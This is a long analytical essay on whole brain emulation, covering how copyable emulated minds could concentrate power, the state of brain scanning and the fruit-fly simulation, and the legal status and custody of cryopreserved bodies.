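# Whole brain emulation and the concentration of power: ownership of preserved bodies and mass copying of minds

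## Brain emulation and why copying minds could shift power

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. An emulation is a computer model of that person's brain, detailed enough to behave as they would. Nobody has built one. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the work into three capabilities: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model.

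The scan records the brain's fine structure, including the connections between its cells. Most scanning methods cannot image large volumes, so technicians would have to cut the brain into pieces first. This is called a destructive scan, and it can happen only once because it destroys the brain. Image-processing software then traces the cells and their connections, estimates how each one responds to signals, and stores the results in a database. To run the model, a computer repeatedly applies the rules for each small part, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

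Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how it produces thought. The economist Robin Hanson, in an essay in Extropy (1994), compared emulation to "porting" a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port software without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. For a brain, the equivalent of that language is the behaviour of small units such as brain cells and the junctions between them, called synapses.

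An emulation has to meet a stricter standard than a simulation, which only has to match outputs. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, a system's state at time t, x(t), changes by a rule f that depends on the inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the system gives an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

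No model of a brain is likely to meet that definition exactly, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two systems that began alike no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done. An employer would need no more than this, since an emulated lawyer can be competent without choosing the exact words the original would have chosen.

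The roadmap also separates several kinds of success. An "individual brain emulation" keeps most of the memories and skills of one person. A "social role-fit emulation" can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside two further questions as poorly understood: whether an emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original. An argument about wealth and power can set them aside too, but it has to assume, for the sake of argument, that emulation is possible and that emulations can do skilled work. Shulman (2010) takes this approach in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, reasoning that a good enough emulation could replace a human in almost any cognitive task whether or not it has mental states. The open questions still matter a great deal morally, because if emulations are conscious, someone who owns a million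 of them is holding a million conscious beings captive.

### Copying, speed and saved states

Three properties of software would make an emulated worker different from a human one.

A brain emulation would be cheap to copy. A template is the saved scan or state of one mind, and a copy is one running instance of it. Two copies of the same template start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train, and that expense recurs with every person. With a template, the training happens once, and each further worker costs only the hardware and power to run it. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines an owner who trains one emulation for a job and then copies it a million times.

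An emulation could also run faster than a brain. Hanson expects the cost of running one to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, and takes a thousand times human speed as typical. At that speed, a year of thought would take less than nine hours. One copy at a thousand times human speed would then cost about as much as a thousand copies at human speed. The buyer would get no more labour for the money but would get it much sooner, which matters a great deal in a race to finish a design or a weapon.

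Finally, an operator could save an emulation's state and return to it later. Shulman describes an employer who saves an emulation regularly, finds the moment when it was working best, and starts a fresh copy from that moment for each short task. When the task is done, the employer deletes the copy and uses the hardware to run the next one. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, though it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies.

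Saved states also have political uses. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky points out that whoever sets up a virtual environment could program it to reset, along with its inhabitants, whenever a chosen fact changed, such as who is in power. He finds this disturbing because it could make an authoritarian government very long-lasting, though the same device could protect basic rights just as firmly.

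### What people cannot sell today

Workers today can sell their labour, but the law forbids slavery, so they cannot sell themselves. They also cannot be copied. These two limits do a lot to spread bargaining power. A hospital does not own its surgeon's skill, and if it wants a second surgeon as good, it has to find and pay another person. Even the richest employer cannot hire a thousand copies of the same worker.

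Emulation would remove the physical limit and leave only the legal one. In the Extropy essay, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She might accept if she thought the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it started out in debt for its hardware. If she kept accepting such offers, a large fraction of contract lawyers would eventually be copies of her.

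In Hanson's example, the lawyer decides whether to copy herself. Suppose instead that another party holds her template and no law requires her consent. Her copies could multiply just as fast, but the holder would choose how many to run, what they work on and who receives their pay. If anyone who owned a server were allowed to run anything on it, including copies of any person, Karnofsky expects the world would turn dystopian very quickly. Theft could have the same result. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves. The holder of a template would need only more computers to add slaves, whereas past slaveholders had to buy them, capture them or raise enslaved children.

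### The chain of conditions

One version of this scenario begins with the dead. Cryonics organisations cool people to very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. The organisation that holds such a body under a contract, gift or trust is its custodian, and a brain kept in this way, or by chemical fixation, is a preserved brain. For a custodian, or anyone who takes over its stores, to gain great power through emulation, all of the following would have to hold:

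1. Someone holds a usable brain. Damage before or during preservation may have destroyed the information that an emulation needs.
2. The holder controls it, in law or in practice. Relatives, courts or the terms of the contract might stand in the way. Practical control can exist without legal title, though, since a completed scan is a file and a thief can run a file.
3. A scan of the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom's case for emulation rests on there being some level of detail, between single atoms and the whole brain, below which a model can ignore the finer events. If no such level exists, they accept that emulation is infeasible.
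4. The holder can make copies without their consent, or on terms that the person accepted before death. A law that gave each emulation a veto over further copying would break the chain here.
5. A copy's labour earns more than it costs to run. Early emulations may cost more than human workers. Later on, competition may push wages down towards the cost of hardware, and Hanson argues that wages that low would remove most of the profit from owning slaves.
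6. The gains stay in few hands. Taxes or rival suppliers could spread them, and so could wide share ownership. Hanson's early essay describes a case in which most ordinary people hold shares in firms that lend to emulations and grow richer while their own wages fall.
7. Wealth becomes political or military power. Governments tax and regulate rich companies, and can seize their assets. A government that seized an emulation project would stop its owner, but would then hold the same power itself.

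Any of these seven conditions could fail, so the whole scenario is less likely than it seems when told as a story. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all seven would hold about 21% of the time. At 50% each, the figure is below 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, and independence is doubtful. A company already earning large profits from copies, for example, could lobby for the consent rules it wanted. A state with its own computing centres could ignore the law on dead bodies.

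A developer could also reach the same outcome more directly by paying living volunteers to be scanned, which would avoid the need to store preserved brains or establish title to bodies. Doubts about cryonics are therefore a reason to give less weight to the role of custodians, but they do little to lessen the concern about mass copying in general.

### From living volunteers to preserved bodies

Most writing on this subject has taken that shorter route. Hanson's 1994 essay, "If Uploads Come First", argued that computers might match the brain's processing power before anyone knew how to write software with human intelligence, in which case ported brains would be the first human-level software. Hanson expected copying to cause a population explosion and a steep fall in wages, and thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. He also argued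 against delaying emulation, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held it back, so the first people scanned after a long delay could multiply faster and gain a larger head start over everyone else.

The 2008 roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, which deliberately left social and economic consequences aside. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, describes plans for a revised edition of the roadmap. Hanson took up the social and economic consequences in November 2008, when he posted a scenario for the arrival of emulations on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Carl Shulman, the economist James Miller and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed it, chiefly over whether the first successful project could use loyal copies to dominate its rivals. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects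 the posts. Shulman's 2010 paper developed the question of loyalty through the idea of a superorganism, a group of related copies whose members will accept deletion for the group's shared aims. Hanson's 2016 book tried to describe a whole society of emulations, generally assuming competitive markets and light regulation.

Hanson's forecasts also depend on other forms of artificial intelligence developing slowly. In his 2016 book, he assumes that AI built without scanning brains will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. That assumption now looks wrong, since AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work. Emulations would probably have to compete with them for it.

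The people in these scenarios are nearly always alive until the scan. In 2008 Hanson expected sales to begin when an emulation cost less than the wages of a profession "with humans available to scan", and Shulman imagined a state choosing loyal experts. In Hanson's book, the first destructive scans are of people at the peak of their careers. Preserved bodies are rarely mentioned. In a note to the Extropy essay, Hanson suggested that many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, if legal permission to dissect their brains proved easier to obtain. In another note, he suggested that patients might want to grant that permission explicitly.

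Cryonics magazine (2017), which the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a custodian in Arizona, publishes for its members and supporters, develops the idea further. A profile of Hanson, who joined Alcor in 1995, reports his prediction that consenting patients are a likely source of the first scanned brains. In the same issue, Miller explains why with a scenario in which engineers have to slice the brain, so they cannot use healthy people, and almost none of the dying agree to take part. Most of the usable brains therefore belong to cryonics patients, and Alcor holds the best of them. The magazine is not a neutral source, and the argument depends heavily on volunteers being scarce. Hanson's original essay assumed that some people would accept the destruction of their brains to become emulations, and that funding them would be very profitable. If that is right, preserved brains only add to the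 supply and give their custodians little leverage.

Cryonics organisations have their own reasons to be interested in emulation. Merkle (2018), in *Revival of Alcor Patients*, lists it as one of three possible routes to revival, along with repair of the frozen tissue by microscopic robots and a complete molecular scan followed by physical reconstruction of the patient. Merkle is concerned with getting patients back rather than with the economists' question of what happens once copies are cheap.

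In *Cryopreservation and current legal problems*, Mullock and Romanis discuss cryonics as a service that companies already sell, which raises questions about contracts and the treatment of the dead whether or not revival ever works. A scenario in which custodians profit from copies has to draw on both this legal work and the economics of copying. The law of the dead affects who may hand over a brain for scanning and on what terms, and the economics of copying affects how much anyone would pay for it.

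## Preserved brains as the starting material

A stored brain is useful to an emulation project only if it still contains what the person had learned. That depends partly on the preservation method and partly on how long the brain went without blood before preservation began.

### Two methods of preservation

Cryonics usually uses vitrification, which aims to turn tissue into a glass-like solid without forming ice crystals. Tomorrow Biostasis, a company in Berlin, promises to send an ambulance and a medical team when a client dies. According to Fortune (2024), the team cools the body with ice and water and infuses it with a cryoprotectant, a chemical that works like antifreeze. The body then goes to Switzerland, where it stays in a container surrounded by liquid nitrogen.

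The cryoprotectant does not always reach every part of the brain, and ice can damage the parts it misses. Tissues also shrink at different rates as they cool from about minus 140°C to minus 196°C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026) warns that the resulting stress can fracture organs and possibly the brain. Storage at around minus 140°C should reduce the cracking. The European Biostasis Foundation in Switzerland received the first storage unit for this temperature large enough to hold a whole body in August 2026, and the unit was still being tested in September.

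Another method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, fixes the brain chemically before cooling it. A technician pumps a fixative through the blood vessels to lock proteins in place, then adds cryoprotectant and lowers the temperature. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, note that this keeps the connections between brain cells and probably the distribution of proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The method suits scanning well because laboratories that map brains also begin by fixing them chemically. But a fixed cell will not simply start working again when it warms up, so the method is much less suited to biological revival.

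Both methods stop the brain's electrical activity, so anything that existed only as activity, such as the last few minutes of short-term memory, is probably lost. Long-term memory seems to survive a pause. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, point out that this has no major effect on the patients' long-term memories or personalities. Worms that had learned a behaviour before cryopreservation also kept it after revival. However, *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* acknowledges that one of its own authors ran the worm study and that nobody has independently replicated it. The worm also has only about 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human.

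For a scan, damage that destroys information is much worse than damage that only displaces it. A crack leaves the broken ends of nerve fibres on either side, and software might match them up. Merkle expects redundancy in the brain's structure to help with this reconstruction. Greater damage would require more computing, until the data became ambiguous and no amount of computing would help. Hours without blood flow are worse than cracks, because cells can die and synapses can disappear.

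Cooling may also make a scan less accurate. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a finding that neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, lose their dendritic spines when chilled. These spines are small bumps where many synapses sit, and they grow back in the same places on rewarming. A living patient recovers from this loss, but a scan of the cold brain might miss spines that would have grown back.

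### How many people are in storage

Three organisations hold most of the people stored outside Russia. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute (2024) published their own totals, and Fortune reported figures from Tomorrow Biostasis. Later counts come from CryoComparisons, an undated website that compares providers, and from Wikiwand's *Cryonics Institute*, a copy of an encyclopedia article.

| Organisation | Its own count | Later count from elsewhere |
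|---|---|---|
| Alcor, Arizona | 189 stored, 1,397 members (end of 2021) | 248 stored, 1,442 members (CryoComparisons) |
| Cryonics Institute, Michigan | 264 stored, 2,255 members (December 2024) | 278 stored, 2,322 members (Wikiwand) |
| Tomorrow Biostasis, Berlin | 4 stored (end of 2023), about 700 members (November 2024) | 20 stored, over 750 members (CryoComparisons) |

The Cryonics Institute's membership total of 2,255 appears to include the 264 people already in storage, since subtracting them leaves 1,991, close to the 1,995 members that CryoComparisons lists. RuNews24's *109 россиян заморозили для будущего воскрешения* (2026) reports 109 frozen Russians in its headline. Altogether, roughly 650 people are in storage and a little over 4,000 living people have signed up. These totals do not show how many of the stored brains are in good condition.

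### Scanning and tracing

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the technical steps between a fixed brain and a running model. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Co-author Philip Shiu is a senior scientist at Eon Systems, a company that builds emulations.

To scan a fixed brain, technicians first cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. Scientists have complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers have identified roughly 16,000 cells in it but have fully checked only 104 neurons.

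A current American project aims to image up to ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years, using two electron microscopes with 91 beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Scaling up from the current project gives a figure closer to 90, so they presumably allow for some gain in speed.

The tracing software makes mistakes that people have to correct. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a finished neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The table below uses their mouse figures for data, microscopes and memory, and their human figure for data. The other figures are simple extrapolations by brain volume or number of neurons.

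| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Image data at 10-nanometre resolution | 1 exabyte | 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes |
| Electron microscopes for a five-year scan | 40 to 50 | over 100,000 |
| Reconstruction at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Memory to run a simple model | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes |

The cost figures are probably too low at today's prices, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. For one human scan to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall nearly ten-thousandfold, to about one cent. It fell about 165-fold between the worm and the zebrafish, over roughly forty years. AI-based tracing has recently cut some kinds of error tenfold or more, so the next fall could come much faster.

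Expansion microscopy may turn out to be cheaper. It swells the tissue so that a light microscope can pick out synapses. One team used it to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take over 300 years to image a mouse brain and nearly 900,000 years to image a human one, so scanning a human brain within a decade would require about 90,000 microscopes.

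Merkle estimates that a destructive scan of a human brain would take about 100 days with a machine that nobody has built yet. An array of probes, spaced 100 nanometres apart, would record every atom on the exposed surface, remove a layer one nanometre deep and repeat. Covering a surface ten centimetres square would take about a trillion probes. Merkle notes that nobody has published a detailed proposal for scanning a whole preserved brain at this level without destroying it.

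### Assigning properties and running the model

A wiring map is not enough to run a brain. Electron microscopy captures the shapes of cells but very little chemistry, so it shows little about which receptors are at a synapse or how easily a neuron fires. Researchers can estimate these properties by recording neurons in a living animal and then mapping the same animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such paired datasets as exceptionally rare. They doubt that anyone will record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future, and hope instead to use worms, fish and flies to learn general rules linking structure to activity.

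This is a particular problem for brains already in storage. Nobody can record a dead person's neurons, so a developer would have to rely on general rules and on data from other people. Some of the best new aids to tracing can't be used on these brains either. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to make neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, which label each cell and make automatic tracing eight times more accurate. Because only living cells can make the proteins, a volunteer could in principle have the treatment before death, but it wouldn't work on a brain preserved in 1995.

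Computing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that one modern graphics chip is fast enough to run a simple model of a mouse brain but has too little memory to hold it. At the same memory per neuron, a human model would need about 4,500 to 9,000 such chips, and large data centres already have more than that. Moving signals between the chips quickly enough is harder, and a more detailed model would need more processing power, memory and communication between chips. Still, a developer who obtained a good human scan might not have to wait long for hardware to run a first copy, though using that copy as a worker would be very expensive.

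### The simulated fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems ran a model of an entire fruit-fly brain inside a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the company combined existing parts, including a map of 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses from an adult female fly. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total away and fires when it passes a threshold. Sensory signals entered the network and motor commands came out. The simulated fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food, although Eon had not trained the model on fly behaviour.

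The map came from a brain that technicians had fixed and sliced, so the simulated fly is good evidence that dead tissue can yield a working model of some behaviour. But its synapses could not change, so it could not learn or form memories. Eon also had to infer which brain signals should produce which movements, because nobody had scanned the fly's body.

Nexithon Technologies gives the model's accuracy as 91%. Before the demonstration, Zanichelli and colleagues reported the same figure for an earlier model of the brain alone, tested against 164 experimental predictions. The figure therefore probably measures success on particular experiments rather than how much of a fly's behaviour the model can reproduce.

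The fly model's lack of memory matters most for the economics of copying. Walking and grooming are instincts shared by the whole species, but an employer buying an emulated engineer would be paying for what that person had learned. The fly model provides no evidence that a scan can recover what an individual has learned.

In September 2026, a team from Google Research, the Janelia research centre and Cambridge published a more complete map, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. It contains 166,700 neurons and, by including the nerve cord, shows part of the pathway between brain and muscles. Proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years, yet only 40.1% of the synaptic connections join two proofread neurons. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need over 20 million person-years of proofreading, so software will have to do nearly all of it.

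The scientists made the male fly's data public for anyone to use, and within days hobbyists were running its nervous system in video games such as Minecraft and Doom. A thief who stole a ready-to-run human scan would need much bigger computers but no more expertise than the hobbyists.

Some modelling projects do not use brain tissue, so a custodian's stored brains would be of no use to them. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 living people. The model might predict patterns of brain activity, but it would not reproduce any one participant's wiring, so in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it would be a simulation.

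### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain could yield

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Thirty-three came from a group who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had abstracts at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. The researchers asked respondents to imagine an ideally preserved animal brain, with recordings available only from other members of the species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory build an emulation with the original's long-term memories. With recordings from the same animal's brain cells, the median rose to 62%.

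Opinions varied widely. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from such a brain, answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The memory specialists gave a median of 30% and the conference group 50%, although with so few specialists the difference could be due to chance. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that brain preservation enthusiasts were more inclined to respond. Kendziorra, one of the authors, works for the European Biostasis Foundation and so has an interest in the answer.

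The 40% figure also assumes that preservation went perfectly. Many people die hours away from a trained team, and their chance must be lower, though the survey does not indicate by how much. Respondents' median date for the first human emulation was 2125, with a 10% chance by 2075. Rapid progress in AI since the survey could bring those dates forward. But if the dates are about right, someone stored today might wait a century, and the custodian would have to stay solvent that whole time.

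### Who would be scanned first

The main reason to expect developers to start with preserved brains is that, as Miller points out, a destructive scan would kill a healthy volunteer. A person in storage is already legally dead and cannot object or change their mind. Custodians also have a reason to develop the technology themselves. Merkle expects mainstream companies to leave some of the work on revival undone, and suggests that wealthy cryonics members could fund it through trusts or foundations. A custodian might therefore have both brains and scanning equipment before most other organisations.

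Merkle's plan also gives custodians a reason to wait. It calls for testing any revival method on human subjects before using it on patients, and lists emulations among the tools for doing this ethically. Someone else would therefore have to be emulated before the patients. A custodian loyal to its patients would not want to risk their only scan on an unproven machine. Very early scans of stored people seem more likely to come from a custodian that had stopped putting its patients first, or from someone who had taken control of its patients.

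About 650 people are in storage, far more than the few dozen that Hanson thought might be enough, so their small number matters less than it seems to. Finding the right person among them is a harder problem. Hanson's condition that a profession have "humans available to scan" is much easier to meet with the living. A developer looking for an outstanding surgeon or chip designer could approach thousands of living candidates, while a custodian might have none in storage, or one who retired decades before dying.

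If a preserved person's skills were outdated, a developer could retrain one copy for several years and then use it as the template. This would work only if the emulation could learn, which the simulated fly could not. Retraining also would not help if the brain had lost much of its structure to dementia or to a long delay before preservation.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose rules that would exclude preserved brains almost entirely. They want the first person emulated to be a living volunteer aged between 21 and 65 who has given informed consent and completed a training period long enough to allow second thoughts. They would bar project staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to take part. They also favour candidates with little desire for power, because they expect the first emulation to become far more intelligent than any human.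 These rules are for a careful project, and a company in a race might ignore most of them. But even a careless company would want to interview and test a candidate before spending billions of dollars on a scan, which it could not do with someone in storage.

The first templates copied in large numbers will probably come from people who were alive shortly before their scan. Developers could choose them for their skills, record their brain activity and preserve them under good conditions. Some could be terminally ill, which would make the ethics and the law somewhat easier. The most likely candidates may include the 4,000 or so living members of cryonics organisations, who have already accepted the idea of preservation. The typical customer of Tomorrow Biostasis is healthy, is between 30 and 40 and works in technology.

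Brains already in storage would be more useful as test material, since a team could learn a lot about tracing human tissue from a brain too damaged to make a good worker. Stored brains would become much more valuable if governments banned fatal scans of living people, including the dying, but allowed scans of the dead. Developers would then need either newly dead donors or the consent of whoever controls the stored bodies.

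## Who controls a preserved body in law

A developer who wanted to scan a stored brain would have to get it from someone entitled to hand it over. Relatives and custodians both have some rights over the body, but these are far more limited than an owner's rights over a car or a house.

### The rule against owning a corpse

English courts have long held that nobody can own a dead body, and American courts adopted the same rule. Leshem (2024), in *Dead Bodies as Quasi-Persons*, shows that US law still applies it strictly to sales and debt collection. Courts treat the sale of a body as a crime, and many states have passed statutes against it. Courts have also refused to let creditors seize a body to force payment of a debt, and many states punish anyone who tries.

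On its own, this rule gave relatives little protection if a stranger interfered with a body, so from the 1870s American courts gave the next of kin limited rights called quasi-property. Relatives may take possession of the body, keep other people away from it and decide how to dispose of it, but they may not use it, profit from it or transfer it. As Leshem explains, the rights exist only so that relatives can carry out their duty to lay the dead to rest decently. A daughter could use them to stop a laboratory from taking her father's brain, but they would not allow her to sell it.

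Lawyers disagree about whether quasi-property counts as property. Some US courts have given it constitutional protection, while others regard it as a fiction that lets judges compensate grieving relatives. The answer affects what relatives can do after a theft. The owner of a stolen painting can sue to get it back, but traditional property claims generally fail for bodies. Relatives often sue for emotional distress instead, but money would be of little use if someone had already sliced and scanned the brain.

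### The exception for skilled work

A body can sometimes become property if somebody works on it. The leading case, *Doodeward v Spence* (1908), concerned a stillborn two-headed baby that a doctor in New Zealand had preserved in spirits. After the doctor died, it was auctioned with his belongings, and a later buyer exhibited it for money until the authorities seized it. Biostasis' *Are cryonics patients….property?*, a column first published in Alcor's magazine in 2013, reports that the High Court of Australia ruled for the buyer by two to one. Chief Justice Griffith reasoned that lawful, skilled work can turn a corpse into something different, and that whoever did the work may keep it. He left open whether this right would hold against someone entitled to the body for burial.

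English courts have since applied the exception unevenly. In 1996 a court refused to treat a brain as property because putting it in preserving fluid had taken so little skill. Two years later, the Court of Appeal held that taking anatomical specimens from the Royal College of Surgeons could be theft, because experts had worked on them. Mullock and Romanis think cryopreservation is closer to the second case, because it changes the body in ways that thawing would not undo. They also see a good counterargument, which is that the specimens were meant to stay specimens, whereas a cryonics customer hopes someone will eventually reverse the process.

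Even if a custodian acquired property rights in a body, relatives might have a competing claim. Mullock and Romanis expect the custodian to win if the executor or next of kin handed the body over willingly, since a court could treat storage as the final disposal and hold that the relatives' rights had ended. If one sibling handed it over without the other's consent, both sides would have an arguable case. The estate might also claim to own the body because it paid for the preservation. In a 2009 case, English judges decided that men owned the sperm a hospital had frozen for them, even though the hospital's staff had done the skilled work.

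The exception might help a scanning company more than a custodian. Fixing a brain, cutting it into thin sections and imaging them takes great skill, and the sections look much more like an anatomical specimen than a frozen patient does. The company would still have to hold the brain lawfully before starting work, so it could not gain title by scanning a stolen one. Rights in the scan are a separate matter.

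### How a custodian gets control

American custodians rely mainly on the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law that every state has adopted in some form. It allows people to donate their organs or give their bodies to medical schools, and a cryonics member uses it to donate their whole body to the custodian for research. *The Legal Status of Cryonics Patients* (Bridge, 1994) explains that this suits cryonics well because a gift signed before death takes away the family's power to dispose of the body in some other way, and because hospitals are used to releasing donated bodies quickly.

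Bridge, a former president of Alcor, also recounts that the organisation had to go to court to use the law. California's health department told Alcor that it was not approved to store bodies, and then that there was no procedure for getting approval. After several years of litigation in *Roe v. Mitchell*, an appeal court held that the state could not use this circular reasoning to stop Alcor from storing patients. Arizona later accepted California's permits as evidence of approval, so Alcor could move there without another lawsuit.

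English law gives the member less certainty. Nobody can leave their body to someone in a will, and funeral instructions are not binding. The executor decides what happens to the body, or the closest relative does if there is no will. A person who wants cryopreservation therefore needs an executor they can trust.

Custodians try to protect themselves with several overlapping documents. Tomorrow Biostasis' *Last Will Instructions* say a client's contract is valid without a will, but recommend one to prevent challenges. The sample text transfers the client's body to the company. Alcor's undated templates include a membership agreement, general terms, a consent form and a special will covering only the body. Its *Last Will and Testament for Human Remains and Authorization of Anatomical Donation* gives Alcor "full and complete custody and control of my human remains" and the status of next of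 kin. Its *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement* also grants Alcor "absolute, unencumbered rights" to the member's remains.

### What the gift allows

The wording about control is very broad, but the stated purpose is narrower. The member makes the gift in the will to further "cryobiological and cryonic research". Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* define cryonics as the study and practice of preserving people in order to revive them. The membership agreement commits Alcor to use its best efforts to revive a member once it judges in good faith that revival would be satisfactory and economically practical.

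The agreement, the general terms and the will do not mention scanning, emulation or copying. They neither explicitly permit dissection, as Hanson had in mind, nor forbid it. A scan intended to bring one person back would fit the stated purpose fairly well, especially since Merkle lists emulation among the possible routes to revival. Running ten thousand copies of the person as workers would be much harder to justify as reviving them. The same problem would arise under the American Cryonics Society's *Consent for Cryopreservation*, in which the member hopes for the restoration of their "life, identity, and health".

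Some ordinary body donation programmes ask more precise questions. FACTS, a forensic anthropology centre at Texas State University, lets donors accept or refuse 3D printing separately on its form. A custodian could add a similar choice about brain scans and copies without a new law.

Alcor may also amend the general terms at any time by giving the member 30 days' written notice, and no clause ends this power when the member dies. It may assign the contract to another party without asking anyone. The member agrees that Alcor is not a trustee and owes them no fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put their interests first. Alcor also keeps the intellectual property in its work product, which could matter a great deal if that work ever included a brain scan.

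A custodian that wanted to sell copies might therefore amend its terms and then claim that the member had agreed in advance to amendments. Someone would have to bring a case, but a judge or arbitrator might well reject this claim because the original gift had a stated purpose and the member never had a chance to object.

### Cases between families and custodians

The first cryonics case in an English court was *Re JS* (2016). JS, a 14-year-old girl with terminal cancer, wanted her body preserved. Her mother supported her, but her estranged father at first objected, partly because he feared having to pay. Mr Justice Jackson gave the mother the sole right to decide what happened to the body and prevented the father from interfering. He did not endorse cryonics or decide who would own the body once it was in storage. After JS died, hospital staff complained that the volunteers who prepared her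 body were disorganised and badly equipped, and the judge called for proper regulation.

The best-known American dispute ended without a ruling. After the baseball player Ted Williams died, his son sent the body to Alcor with the agreement of his sister Claudia. Their older half-sister, Barbara, went to court to have it returned for cremation, and several friends said Williams had wanted to be cremated. The younger children produced a short handwritten note, with Williams's signature, in favour of preservation. Barbara dropped the case after the family settled a separate dispute over money, and the body stayed at Alcor.

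The Iowa Court of Appeals decided a dispute of this kind in 2010. Orville Richardson had signed up with Alcor, but his brother and sister buried him instead. More than a year after his death, the court ordered them to allow his exhumation so that Alcor could take the body. His brain must have been in very poor condition by then, but the ruling shows that a signed gift of one's body can override relatives' wishes even after burial.

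The case of Laurence Pilgeram was about whether the custodian, Alcor, had honoured its contract. Pilgeram had arranged for Alcor to preserve his whole body, however damaged, and funded this with $200,000 from his life insurance. When he died in California in 2015, aged 90, Alcor's technicians took only his head. His son Kurt received the ashes of the rest by post. Court records show that Alcor gave Kurt several explanations, including decay, unpaid membership dues and the wait for a permit to move a whole body across state lines. Kurt sued for damages, including for his own anxiety and stress. Mullock and Romanis report no final judgment, and doubt that he would have had much of a claim in England, where the contract would have belonged to his father's estate. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* allows it to preserve the head and body separately if transport delays threaten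 the brain.

These cases mostly depended on what the dead person had wanted, and none concerned what a custodian may do with a body already in its care. Mullock and Romanis expect English judges to give the dead person's wishes a lot of weight in future disputes too. That would help a custodian trying to keep someone preserved, but would count against one that tried to scan and copy a person who had asked only to be revived.

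### How control could pass to someone else

Most cryonics members choose a custodian because they trust the people who run it. Those people will be replaced many times if storage lasts a century, and the custodian itself may not survive.

Insolvency is the most obvious danger. American creditors could not take the bodies, but they might be able to take the building and the storage tanks, and then someone would have to move the bodies quickly. Alcor keeps money for patient care in a separate trust, partly to protect it from lawsuits. If Alcor dissolved, its terms would require it to look for another organisation to store the remains. If it found none, it could preserve them chemically. Alcor would give 90 days' notice to any contacts the member had named, but it would not have to release the body to them.

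A company that wanted brains to scan might be the only one willing to pay to store them. Alcor warns members that a successor could have different policies, and that it "does not guarantee the actions or good faith of any such organization". If nobody took the bodies, officials might treat them as unclaimed. Maryland's anatomy board distributes unclaimed bodies to medical schools and research institutions, charging about $140 for a whole body and $84 for a head or torso. Nearly every state once passed a law of this kind, though a court might decide that such laws do not apply to someone who had signed a document donating their body for another purpose.

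A solvent custodian could also be sold or merged. The *Biostasis* column points out that Arizona's gift law bans the sale of body parts for transplant or therapy, but not the sale of whole bodies donated for research. It tentatively concludes that such sales may be legal, in which case preserved people could have a market value and become "hostages in lawsuits" against their custodian. This reading is doubtful, because Leshem finds that American courts treat selling a body as a crime at common law.

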